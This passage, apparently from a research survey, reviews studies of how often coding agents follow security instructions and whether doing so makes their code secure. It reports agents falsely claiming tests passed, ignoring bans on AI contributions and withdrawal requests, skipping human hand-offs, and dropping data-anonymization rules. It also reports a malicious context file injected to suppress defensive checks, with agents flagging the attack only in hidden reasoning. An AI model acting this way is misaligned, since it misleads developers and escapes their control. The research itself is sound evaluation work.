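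Detection is also incomplete, because a model that recalls the idea of a fix but writes it differently leaves no copied comment. The League has started to look at earlier drafts for this reason. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases, the model recalled the structure of the fix and then wrote something different.

In LSCBench, Wu and colleagues try to block leaks before the coding agent starts. They delete the change history, along with compiled programs, installed copies of the project and caches that might hold the original code. They then rebuild the test image so that nobody can recover the deleted files, and they cut off network access. The agent that writes the task description never sees the fix, and people then check each clause for hints. In Function tasks, they remove a whole function where possible, because removing only the lines that the fix changed would reveal where the problem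 was.

None of this prevents models from recalling code they saw in training, and 115 of the 150 scenarios come from public vulnerabilities. The other 35 are based on companies' internal code, which models are less likely to have seen. But those scenarios are all in Java and involve different weaknesses, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of recall. Recall also doesn't always help. Security experts who reviewed 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

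## Measuring whether an agent followed a security instruction

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly give an agent a general security reminder or none, so vulnerable code doesn't show whether the agent would have followed a specific rule. The adherence rate measures how often an agent follows such a rule. The main difficulty is deciding which cases the rule applies to and what counts as following it.

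### From a rule to a rate

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned 823 contribution rules from 12 open-source projects into small checking programs. The rules concern things like tests, documentation and commit messages, but the procedure also works for security. Each program has a precondition, which determines whether the rule applies, and a post-condition, which determines whether the agent followed it. For the download endpoint's rule, "resolve the path and reject anything outside the upload folder", the measurement takes five steps:

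1. Isolate the instruction. One sentence in a context file may contain several rules, so Dang and colleagues had a language model split such sentences. Splitting can go too far. If "resolve the path" and "reject anything outside" became separate rules, code that resolves a path and then opens it anyway would score 50%.
2. Restate it as observable behaviour. One version is "the code resolves the path and compares it with the upload folder before opening the file". Another is "the endpoint refuses a request for `../uploads_private/keys.txt`". The prefix comparison without the slash satisfies the first version and fails the second.
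3. Decide when it applies. A sensible condition is that the agent added or changed code that builds a file path from user input. An endpoint that looks files up by number in a fixed list never does this, so it would not count either way. If the condition were "the agent added a download endpoint", the same code would count as a violation.
4. Check each case and record whether the agent followed the rule, broke it, or had no occasion to apply it.
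5. Divide. Suppose the agent makes ten commits, four of them build a path from user input, and three of those four contain the check. The adherence rate is 3/4, or 75%. Counting the six irrelevant commits as successes would raise it to 90%.

The choice in step 2 determines how much information the adherence rate adds beyond the security score. A check that attacks the endpoint is a security test, so an adherence rate based on it would largely repeat the security score. Inspecting the code's structure, with a script or with a model that judges code against secure-coding principles, can reveal code that follows the rule but is still vulnerable.

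The checking program can also be wrong. Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write the programs and tested each one on three invented examples: one that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and one the rule doesn't apply to. Two people with software engineering experience reviewed 150 of the programs and accepted 87.2%, but Dang and colleagues count 64% of the programs as only approximating their rule.

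### Instructions that leave no trace in the code

Checking whether an agent followed the rule "run the scanner before committing" requires the agent's log of commands and edits, because the committed code can look the same whether or not the agent ran the scanner. A strict check requires a scan between each commit and the last edit before it. A looser check that accepts any earlier scan would pass an agent that scans a file, edits it again and commits the new version unscanned.

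Evaluators also have to decide whether a scan that crashes counts as following the instruction. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines rules that require contributors to run a project's checks before submitting. It counts any required check that ran, even if the check failed or hit a resource limit. It doesn't accept an agent's claim that a check ran as evidence, because some agents wrote that all tests had passed when the log contained no matching command.

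Researchers miss many violations without the log. Only 73 of Dang and colleagues' 823 rules need evidence from it, but in runs that solved the task, 50.3% of the violations appeared in the log and not in the final submission. Public repositories usually don't include the log, only the finished commits.

### How often context files mention security

The survey of 2,300 context files described earlier found security requirements in 14.5% of them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) found them more often. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for passages with words such as "must" and "never", then used a language model to pick out those about security. The model picked 870 of the 4,661 passages, and these came from 201 repositories, 42% of the sample. The true share may be higher, because the search missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a person read in full.

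The gap between 14.5% and 42% is partly due to different definitions. Yan counts any rule whose violation could harm security or privacy. According to the model's labels, 62% of the 870 passages concern destructive commands, authorization or approvals, such as a rule to commit only when asked. Many of these govern what the agent may do and don't address how to make its code secure.

Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, manually analysed 65 instruction files for the code editor Cursor. About 4.4% of the content they labelled concerned security, including access control, though they warn that the sample is not representative. Some instructions were concrete, such as "Use Laravel's prepared statements to prevent SQL injection". Others, such as "Security best practices are followed", were too vague for any program to check.

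Software can enforce some rules regardless of what the model decides. For example, Claude Code's permission settings can block a given command or file path. But Yan found that only about 4% to 16% of the security rules match a built-in control, depending on how closely the control has to fit the rule. "Never commit secrets" has no match because the controls check commands and paths, not the contents of a commit. Unless the developer adds a separate check, such as a script that runs at every commit, a rule without a matching control works only if the model follows it.

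### Adherence in real projects

Voria and colleagues measured how often agents follow context files in public projects. They collected 621 snapshots, each a distinct version of a context file, and linked each one to the commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while it was in force. The commit dataset has 6,541 commits from 268 repositories.

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the snapshots and kept the 6,552 it judged to be explicit, actionable (asking for a concrete step) and observable in a commit's files, message or branch name. "Run the scanner", for example, is not observable in this sense. A manual check of 84 snapshots showed that the model had labelled some unobservable instructions as observable, so 6,552 is an upper bound.

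Each instruction then needed its own checking script, but Voria and colleagues had no correct answers to test the scripts against. They had a model write both the scripts and the tests, and looked for agreement:

1. For each instruction, the model writes ten candidate scripts and, separately, ten fixtures. A fixture is a pair of invented commits, one that follows the instruction and one that breaks it.
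2. Every script runs on every fixture, which makes 100 combinations.
3. The best script has to pass at least two fixtures.
4. At least one other script has to pass 60% or more of the fixtures that the best script passed.

The idea is that independently written scripts are unlikely to agree by chance. Both thresholds are low, however, and a script can qualify even if it fails eight of its ten fixtures. Voria and colleagues first required identical verdicts, but almost no scripts met that standard. With the looser rule, 4,123 instructions (62.9%) received a script.

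An applicability filter then selects the commits to check, which are all those that touch a file of the same type as one in the instruction's fixtures. Instructions about commit messages or branch names apply to every commit. If the fixtures for the download rule contained only Python files, the filter would select even a commit that only changes a date format in a Python file. A script that checks for unsafe paths would find none in that commit and record a success.

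After filtering, 2,053 instructions had at least one applicable commit, which gave 18,594 checks. The mean adherence rate per instruction was 59.8%, but most instructions were far from that mean. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% in only some of the applicable commits. This split is partly because 26.3% of the instructions had exactly one applicable commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%. Checking that an agent follows a few of the rules in a context file is therefore weak evidence that it follows the rest.

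These rates don't show that the instructions caused the behaviour. An agent may resolve file paths without being told to, and nobody observed the same agents on the same work without the context file. The scripts also examine whole files, not just the changed lines, so an agent can get credit for a check that somebody else wrote or blame for an old violation.

Instructions for Copilot had a mean adherence rate of 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The agents worked in different projects under different instructions, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

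### What remained of the security instructions

Few security instructions made it through every stage of the study.

| Stage | Security instructions | All instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and actionable | 118 | 8,726 |
| Also observable | 99 | 6,552 |
| Received a working script | 48 | 4,123 |
| Had at least one applicable commit | 18 | 2,053 |
| Mean adherence rate | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| Median adherence rate | 98.7% | 100% |

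We can't conclude that agents follow security instructions about as often as other instructions from a sample of only 18. If the rates for those 18 vary as much as those in the full sample, a 95% interval around their mean runs from roughly 35% to 82%.

The mean and median together also imply that agents followed ten of the 18 instructions in at least 97% of applicable commits, and the other eight in about 8% on average. Moving an instruction from one group to the other would change the mean by about 5 percentage points.

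The 18 are also not a random sample of security instructions. They are the ones that a fairly small language model could write an acceptable script for and that concerned file types agents happened to change. Checking a rule like the one for the download endpoint requires following user input through the program, which seems harder to script than checking whether a certain file was committed. Some rules that affect security, such as those on input validation, may also have been classified under other categories, like implementation details.

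### Errors in the checking scripts

One member of the team compared 94 of the accepted scripts with their instructions and found that 67 (71.3%) checked the right thing. At that rate, about five of the 18 security scripts would be faulty.

The most common error was to treat an example as a requirement. For example, a context file might say that uploads go in a folder "such as `/srv/app/uploads`". A faulty script might require that exact text and reject correct code that refers to the folder by the name `UPLOADS`. Such errors make adherence look lower than it is.

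Many scripts also overstate adherence because they look for a violation and report success if they find none. When Voria and colleagues ran the 4,123 accepted scripts on a commit that touched nothing relevant, 62.3% reported that the agent had followed the instruction. The fixtures could not expose this flaw because they included no example to which the instruction doesn't apply. Dang and colleagues included such an example in their tests. The applicability filter removes many irrelevant commits, but it keeps those that touch the right type of file for an unrelated reason.

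Voria and colleagues describe their rate of non-adherence as a minimum because of these lenient scripts, but they also say that the net effect of the lenient and overly strict scripts is unknown. The overly strict scripts raise the rate, so it isn't a reliable minimum.

Script errors may also inflate the number of instructions that agents appear to always follow or never follow, because a faulty script may well give the same result every time. If 29% of the 2,053 tested instructions had faulty scripts, about 590 would be affected. Agents appeared never to follow 766 instructions, so faulty scripts could account for a substantial part of that group.

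### Four ways to average

Adherence rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers average them differently. Suppose an agent works on four tasks under three rules. The path rule applies only to the first task, and the scanner rule doesn't apply to the fourth because the agent commits nothing there.

| Task | Path rule | Scanner rule | No passwords in logs | Rules followed |
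|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | followed | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | does not apply | followed | followed | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | does not apply | broken | followed | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | does not apply | does not apply | followed | 1 of 1 |

These results give four different rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per instruction | mean of 0/1, 1/3 and 4/4 | 44% |
| Pooled | 5 of 8 cases | 63% |
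| Per task | mean of 1/3, 2/2, 1/2 and 1/1 | 71% |
| All rules met | 2 of 4 tasks | 50% |

The agent broke the path rule the only time it applied. The rule counts for a third of the per-instruction rate but only an eighth of the pooled rate. Many security rules seldom apply, so pooling can hide an agent's failure to follow them.

Voria and colleagues use the per-instruction rate. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the pooled rate and calls it the constraint success rate (CSR), while *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses CSR for the per-task rate. *AGENTIF* and *OctoBench* both call the all-rules-met rate ISR.

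The all-rules-met rate falls as the list of rules gets longer. If an agent follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all the rules 73% of the time when there are three, but only 28% of the time when there are twelve. Every rule also counts equally, so a badly worded commit message lowers the rate as much as a path traversal vulnerability.

OctoBench has 217 coding tasks with about 33 checks each, and language models read logs of the agent's actions to decide which checks it passed. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of eight models, passed an average of 85.6% of the checks per task but passed every check on only 28.1% of tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed every check on fewer than 1% of tasks, so its failures must cluster in particular tasks. Several members of the team that built OctoBench work at MiniMax, whose model M2.1 came second.

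An average also depends on which runs it covers. Dang and colleagues report that agents broke 43.1% of applicable rules, but in runs that solved the task, agents broke an average of 7.7 of 22.6 applicable rules (34%).

### Controlled tests of instruction following

In a controlled test, researchers can choose the rules, keep a log of the agent's actions and compare its behaviour with and without an instruction. None of the tests described here focuses on security instructions, so they show how well models follow rules in general.

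AgentIF, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues, contains 707 long instructions from 50 real applications of language models, with an average of 11.9 requirements each. A program, a language model or a combination of the two checks each requirement. OpenAI's o1-mini met 59.8% of all requirements, the highest rate of any model tested, but no model met every requirement in more than 27.2% of cases. o1-mini also met 59.8% of the plainly stated requirements, but only 37.5% of those that apply under a certain condition. Security rules are often conditional, like the download rule. However, the models tested are older and each gave a single response, so these percentages are a poor guide to current coding agents.

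*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow instructions that arrive over several rounds of conversation. It has 122 programming tasks and 879 additional instructions, such as a request to handle a certain error, and each instruction has its own test. On tasks that need no other project code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.0% without an additional instruction, 50.9% with one, and 26.4% over several rounds.

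The scoring explains at least part of this drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model forgets its instructions. In each round, the code has to pass the original tests and the tests for every instruction so far. This makes the score an all-rules-met rate that also requires working code, so it would tend to fall even if the model followed each new instruction as well as the last. The models in this study are also old, and they worked without a harness.

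Dang and colleagues tested newer models in two harnesses on 500 repository tasks. They gave the agents the address of each project's rules and told them to look there first. The agents tried to open the rules in only 28.9% of runs and got any of the text in 12.6%. When the rules were in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and adherence rose by about 9 percentage points. A low adherence rate may therefore mean that the agent never read the rule, though most violations remained when the rules were easy to find.

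RepoComplianceBench (Yang et al.) comes closest to testing the scanner rule. It has 106 tasks from 49 repositories whose maintainers have written rules for AI contributions. One group of tasks requires the agent to run certain checks before submitting, and the table gives the share of runs in which the agent ran them. Each figure in the first two columns is based on 25 or 26 valid runs.

| Agent | Repository as it was | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one message naming the broken rule |
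|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 46% | 97% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 90% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 evidently runs checks by habit, whether or not a rule asks for them. Its 92% would count as excellent adherence in a study of finished commits, but across all rule types, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of runs where it did not load automatically.

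Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md made no clear difference for any of the four agents, although the paper's summary says quoting rules helps with verification. Telling an agent which rule it had broken worked far better, but a developer would first have to build a checker that identifies which rule applies and detects the violation.

Rules that require an agent to stop had much less effect. When a repository banned AI contributions, no agent declined the work unprompted. After a message quoting the ban and requesting withdrawal, GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its 30 contributions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most compliant of the four agents, withdrew 7 of 30. When a rule required leaving a step to a human, no agent did so unprompted, but each had only 9 or 10 runs, so an agent's true rate could be as high as about a third. After a message naming the broken rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro handed the step over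 in 3 of 9 runs, and the other three agents still never did. A security rule such as "leave changes to the login code to a human" requires the same kind of restraint.

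## When following an instruction and writing secure code come apart

An adherence rate for a security rule is useful only to the extent that following the rule makes the code harder to attack. As the download endpoint showed, code can follow a rule and still be vulnerable, or be safe without following it. Some instructions even make code less secure when an agent follows them faithfully.

### Four outcomes for working code

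Patir and colleagues compared the two properties directly in programs that passed the functional tests of CWEval or BaxBench. They checked whether the benchmark's attack failed against each program and whether the code contained the defence that established secure-coding principles require. These principles are short rules, such as validating input or resolving a path before opening a file. They come from two public catalogues, OWASP's checklist for web developers and the CERT standards for C and C++.

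The table shows the four possible outcomes, each with a case from the study.

| | The attack fails | The attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The code implements the principles | Secure and compliant: a database query receives the username and password as separate parameters | Compliant but vulnerable: a header check tests for valid UTF-8 but lets line breaks through |
| The code doesn't implement them | Secure by another route: a path check stops the attack in a way the judges did not expect | Neither: a web page displays user input without escaping it |

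"Compliant" here means that the code follows the principles, not that the agent obeyed an instruction. The prompts generally didn't name the principles, so a model could write compliant code simply because it usually writes code that way.

### How the judging models decide

Developers can often stop an attack in more than one way, so Patir and colleagues express the acceptable defences against each attack as a formula. For the download endpoint, it might look like this:

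`(resolve the path AND check that it is inside the upload folder) OR (look the file up in a fixed list)`

Code complies if it implements every principle in at least one of the bracketed sets. Under this formula, the prefix comparison without the slash would probably count as compliant but vulnerable, and the version with the slash as secure and compliant. The endpoint that looks files up in a fixed list would also be secure and compliant. If the formula lacked its second bracket, the same endpoint code would count as "secure by another route".

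The measurement has four steps:

1. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, read the task, the attack, its CWE number and a list of candidate principles. Each proposes sets of principles that would stop the attack.
2. GPT-5 nano settles their disagreements and writes the final formula. The study has 176 formulas, with an average of three relevant principles per attack.
3. The same two models read each working program and decide, principle by principle, whether the code implements it. For a web application, they look at all the relevant project files. GPT-5 nano again settles disagreements.
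4. The formula converts these answers into a verdict on compliance. The benchmark's own attack decides whether the code is secure.

To validate the method, a human annotator checked 100 formulas and 100 compliance verdicts:

| What the annotator checked | Result |
|---|---|
| The formula contains at least one defence that would stop the attack | 87% of formulas |
| The formula lacks a necessary principle | 12% of formulas |
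| Principle-by-principle labels, both models together | F1 of 84.0% |
| The same labels, GPT-5 nano alone | F1 of 76.7% |
| The same labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | F1 of 72.3% |
| Final verdict on compliance | 82.3% correct |

The last figure weights each of the four outcomes by its share of the full data. GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 19.5% of the labels. GPT-5 nano also broke the ties, which is not ideal, but the combination still did better than either model alone.

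In the validation, the annotator checked whether each formula contained a sufficient defence, but not whether it listed every sufficient defence. A formula that lists only one of three valid defences would pass this check but still mark secure code that uses either of the other two as non-compliant.

### More secure code than compliant code

Each record in Patir and colleagues' data pairs one working program with one attack. The most common outcome was code that was both secure and compliant. In 1,100 records the code was secure but not compliant, and in 287 it was compliant but vulnerable. A developer who accepted code only when the judges found it compliant would have rejected those 1,100 secure cases and accepted the 287 vulnerable ones.

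Judging errors probably inflate both counts. According to the annotator's labels, the judges missed about 11% of the principles the code implemented, and about 20% of the principles they credited were absent. A missed principle can move a record from "secure and compliant" to "secure by another route", and a falsely credited one can move a record that is neither secure nor compliant to "compliant but vulnerable". Because so many records are secure and compliant, even a modest miss rate could substantially inflate the 1,100 counted as "secure by another route".

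Some of the 1,100 may also be insecure, since a secure verdict means only that the benchmark's attacks failed. But many are probably secure, because the web framework in BaxBench often blocks an attack through its own path handling or authorization code, so the defence isn't in the place the formula checks.

### A header check that let line breaks through

A web server's reply begins with headers, one per line. If a user can put a line break into a header's value, whatever follows the break becomes a new part of the reply. MITRE's *CWE-113* gives the example of a blog that puts an author's name in a header. An attacker can submit a name followed by a line break and the opening line of a second reply. This splits the server's reply in two, and the attacker controls everything in the second part.

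In one of Patir and colleagues' tasks, Qwen2.5-14B with SafeCoder's security training had to handle such a header. Its code accepted only certain types of header and checked that the value could be encoded as UTF-8, a standard text encoding. Line breaks are valid in UTF-8, so the attack succeeded. One more line of code, rejecting control characters, would have prevented it. The judges still credited the code with input validation and output encoding.

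A UTF-8 check does nothing about line breaks, though it can easily look like the right defence. MITRE recommends specifying an encoding such as UTF-8 for this weakness so that the receiving program interprets the text correctly.

Patir and colleagues blame the principle for being too abstract, because "validate the input" leaves open which property to check. Under the more precise rule "reject any value that contains a line break", the same code would fail on both compliance and security. But the judges could also be at fault, since a person might reasonably decide that a check ignoring the dangerous characters doesn't validate the input at all.

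Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, describe a similar mistake. An agent was asked to repair code that passed user input to a system command. It limited the input's length but kept the unsafe call, and the patch passed tests that used only harmless input. In 1,030 runs with GPT-4o-mini, an old model, they confirmed 170 vulnerable patches that passed the functional checks. The agent left out a necessary defence in 48% of these, introduced a new vulnerability in 31%, and wrote an incomplete defence in 21%. The true share of incomplete defences may be higher, because Bai and colleagues chose patches for review partly by a risk score that is lower when the code contains certain safeguards.

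### A path check outside the expected pattern

The opposite mismatch occurred in a path traversal task. The Codex agent's code checked that the resolved path stayed inside the destination folder, and the attack failed. The judges still marked the code as non-compliant, because the formula required either a list of allowed values or an explicit step that resolves the path.

Patir and colleagues treat this as a gap in the formula. It could also be a judging error, since code has to resolve a path before it can check where it leads. To prevent path traversal, they themselves advise resolving the path and then confining it to a folder, which the download endpoint's rule also requires. The same code would therefore comply with that rule and fail the formula.

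Each kind of mismatch has several possible explanations, and they call for different remedies:

| Outcome | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant but vulnerable | The rule is too vague | Name the exact property to check, then judge the code again |
| Compliant but vulnerable | The formula lacks a necessary principle | Write code that meets only the formula, then attack it |
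| Compliant but vulnerable | The judges credited a defence that isn't there | Have a person read the code |
| Secure by another route | The formula lacks a valid defence | Add the defence, then judge the code again |
| Secure by another route | The judges missed a defence | Have a person read the code |
| Secure by another route | The attack was too weak | Try other attacks |

Code can also follow a precise rule and still be insecure because the rule is too narrow. For example, a rule might require a download endpoint to confine every path to the upload folder. An endpoint that follows this rule could still let any user download another user's invoices, and a test for path traversal wouldn't detect the problem.

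### Rules that oppose security

Some project rules favour speed or convenience over security. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put such rules in AGENTS.md and gave agents 12 coding requests in a row. They tested three fairly old models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

One rule required the agent to rely on an earlier login check instead of checking the user's token again before sensitive operations, but the code contained comments in favor of checking again. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift when the rule required the extra check and the comments were in favor of speed.

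GPT-5 mini would fail completely if judged by its adherence rate, even though each violation added a security check. Researchers who average adherence over many rules therefore need to separate rules that improve security from rules that weaken it.

Agents sometimes drifted towards the less safe option. When comments argued that the full data were more useful, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke an explicit rule and exported user data without anonymizing it. Saebo and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can edit the code could invent a security concern to make an agent ignore a legitimate rule.

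The projects in this experiment were small and the rules somewhat artificial, because each had to force a choice between two options that a script could recognise. The script couldn't distinguish deliberate violations from mistakes. When a rule required agents to hard-code passwords, without any comments against it, the script recorded violations that a judging model did not classify as intentional.

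### Context files that discourage defensive checks

An attacker who can change a context file, for example through a pull request, can give the agent instructions without touching the developer's prompt. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested whether this makes the agent's code less secure. For each of 12 types of weakness, they wrote a context file that recommended leaving out defensive checks as good engineering practice, and a stronger version that required leaving them out.

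The agents tested were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which agents fill in missing code in C and C++ projects. It attempted every task once without a malicious file and once with each version of the file. Code counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input that had crashed the original program.

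The files had no clear effect. The share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, or at most three tasks, depending on the agent and the version. Four of the six changes were improvements. Santos de Moura and colleagues calculate that a change of fewer than six tasks could be due to chance, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of 10 or 15 points for a single agent.

Pooling the agents gives a more precise estimate. The study has 204 pairs of solutions to the same task, one written with a malicious file and one without. In 15 pairs only the solution written with the file was secure, and in another 15 only the solution written without it was. The estimated average effect is therefore zero, give or take roughly 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because both versions share the same baseline runs. A large average effect on these tasks is unlikely, even though the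 conditions favoured the attacker because each file targeted the exact weakness that the task tested and the repository contained no other instructions.

The study measured whether the code was secure, but not how often the agents followed the context file. They may have ignored it, or left out checks that made no difference to the one attack in the test. In at least one case, Claude Code reported in its final message that it had followed the file. It said it had added no extra bounds checks because the file called for none, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a crash. This code failed the security test, while the code written without the file passed.

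Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The two OpenCode agents mentioned it almost only in their reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions, an agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in only four of the final messages. Spotting the attack also didn't reliably protect the code, which was less secure than in the runs without a file in three of the 18 sessions and more secure in two.

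### Matching the existing style

An instruction that doesn't mention security can also make code less secure. If a developer asks an agent to match the style of existing code that contains a vulnerability, the agent may copy the vulnerability. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents the same task in versions of a project that differed only in the security of the existing code.

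The first experiment had 96 tasks. In each, the agent built a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished applications, which it didn't need for the task. The second had 20 tasks in which the agent filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. In a task from OpenSC, a library for smart cards, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file with similar logic. The agent checked the length of a path when that file did, but left the check out when the file lacked it, and the attack then succeeded.

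The table gives the average change in the share of successful solutions when the prompt contained no extra instruction.

| Task | Comparison | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| New web application | Insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 |
| New web application | Secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 |
| New web application | Insecure neighbours instead of secure ones | −7.8 |
| C/C++ project | Insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 |

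The comparable figures are 7.8 and 35.4 points, because the 3.4-point figure uses projects with no neighbouring applications as its baseline. The effect is probably larger in the C/C++ projects because the agent has to read the surrounding code to do the task. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also selected these tasks because the project contained closely similar code. The scoring differs too, since a web application had to pass functional and security tests, while the C/C++ code only had to compile and withstand one attack.

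All five agents in the C/C++ experiment scored 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% to 42%. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the project's structure and style, the gap widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points.

In the web applications, the style instruction strengthened the influence of both secure and insecure neighbouring code. With the instruction, the loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points for GLM 5.3, and secure neighbours helped all three agents tested more than they did without it. Following the instruction can therefore make code more or less secure, depending on what code the agent finds to copy.

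Warning agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect in the C/C++ projects, and so did a general security reminder, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. In the web applications, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents given the style instruction. The warning seems to have made agents copy less overall without making them better at choosing what to copy.

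Agents often recognised the vulnerability when asked to review their code, but they seldom mentioned it otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of final messages accompanying vulnerable code and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. A review step could catch some of these vulnerabilities, but Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues requested reviews only of vulnerable code, so their experiment didn't measure how often a review would raise false alarms.

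## How security instructions change the scores

An agent can follow a security instruction without making its code safer, so a developer can't judge from an adherence rate whether the instruction was worth adding. Researchers measure the instruction's effect by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. In most of these experiments, the instruction makes the working code more secure, but often less of the code works.

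### Comparing results task by task

In this paired design, the model, harness, tasks and tests stay the same and only the instruction changes. Only tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other provide evidence of an effect.

Suppose ten tasks have different results with the instruction than without it, eight better and two worse. If the instruction had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. The net gain of six tasks could therefore be luck. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. A small experiment can also easily miss a real effect.

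### Capability failures and specification failures

A low security score can result from either of the failures Farinha distinguishes. In a capability failure, the agent can't write the defence, while in a specification failure, it didn't know the task called for one. If an agent leaves the path check out of the download endpoint but writes a correct one when given the rule, the original failure was a specification failure. If it has the rule and still leaves out the slash, the failure is at least partly one of capability.

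Specification failures seem to be common. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) found scenarios in which models wrote mostly insecure applications by default but almost only secure ones after a security reminder, so they could evidently write the defence. In *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents saw the security tests that their code had failed, but not the name of the vulnerability. They fixed 85.7% of the vulnerabilities without breaking the code.

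Stating the requirements also reveals two other causes of failure. First, the instruction may not cover the weakness under test. In one of Farinha's tasks, none of the agent's 41 requirements concerned text patterns that take extremely long to evaluate, and the code failed the test for that weakness. Second, the code may meet the requirement but fail because the test doesn't allow for how it does so, which mattered a great deal in his results.

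### Farinha's two experiments

Farinha gave the model security requirements that a server had selected by matching terms in the task description. The server had no access to the benchmarks' tests. Farinha designed the server and wrote the manual it uses, and no outside experts have reviewed the manual.

The first experiment used 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, where a language model judges the test results. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each task once with the requirements and once without.

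| | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all security tests | 44.1% (26 tasks) | 78.0% (46 tasks) |
| Passed all functional tests | 42.4% (25 tasks) | 33.9% (20 tasks) |
| Joint score | 20.3% (12 tasks) | 30.5% (18 tasks) |
| Secure share of working code | 48% | 90% |

The security gain is very unlikely to be luck, since 23 tasks changed from failing to passing and only 3 changed the other way. The number of path traversal tests passed rose from 16 to 30 out of 34. The joint score improved on eight tasks and got worse on two, the same split as in the coin-toss example above, so its rise is not statistically significant. Farinha had chosen the joint score as his main measure before the run, so the experiment is inconclusive by his own standard.

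Much of the security gain came in programs that failed a functional test, including those for 17 of the 23 tasks that gained a perfect security result. In two of these tasks the code didn't run at all, and the judge passed it on every security test after reading it.

Farinha wrote seven versions of the instruction that tells the agent to use the server, and his trial runs included 33 of the 59 tasks in the final experiment, so the instruction may suit those tasks better than new ones. He also had to repair a fault in the benchmark's software that stopped 22 of the programs written with requirements from starting. Before the repair, the joint score with requirements was 11 tasks, one fewer than without them. The repair looks fair because it treated both conditions alike and left the results without requirements unchanged. The rise in the joint score depends on the repair, but the security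 gain doesn't, because 44 tasks already passed every security test before it.

The second experiment used the 28 scenarios of BaxBench, which attacks the running application. In the direct run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single reply, from a prompt to which a separate agent had added the requirements. In the other two runs, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 fetched the requirements itself. The rows marked "tested weaknesses" use a prompt by Vero and colleagues that names the weaknesses the tests check. FastAPI and Flask are Python web frameworks.

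| Run | Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, FastAPI | none | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Direct, FastAPI | requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Direct, FastAPI | tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| Claude Code, FastAPI | none | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Claude Code, FastAPI | requirements | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Claude Code, FastAPI | tested weaknesses | 22 | 20 | 91% |
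| Claude Code, Flask | none | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Claude Code, Flask | requirements | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Claude Code, Flask | tested weaknesses | 18 | 15 | 83% |

In the direct run, the requirements cut the number of working but vulnerable applications from nine to three. They also cut the total number of working applications by five, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. In the Claude Code runs, that number fell slightly.

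Farinha emphasises that his requirements made working code about as secure as the prompt that names the tested weaknesses did. This is true in two of the three runs, but in the two FastAPI runs his requirements produced five fewer applications that were both working and secure. None of these differences in the joint score is statistically significant. He estimates that 28 scenarios gave only about a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-point improvement, so a useful gain or loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

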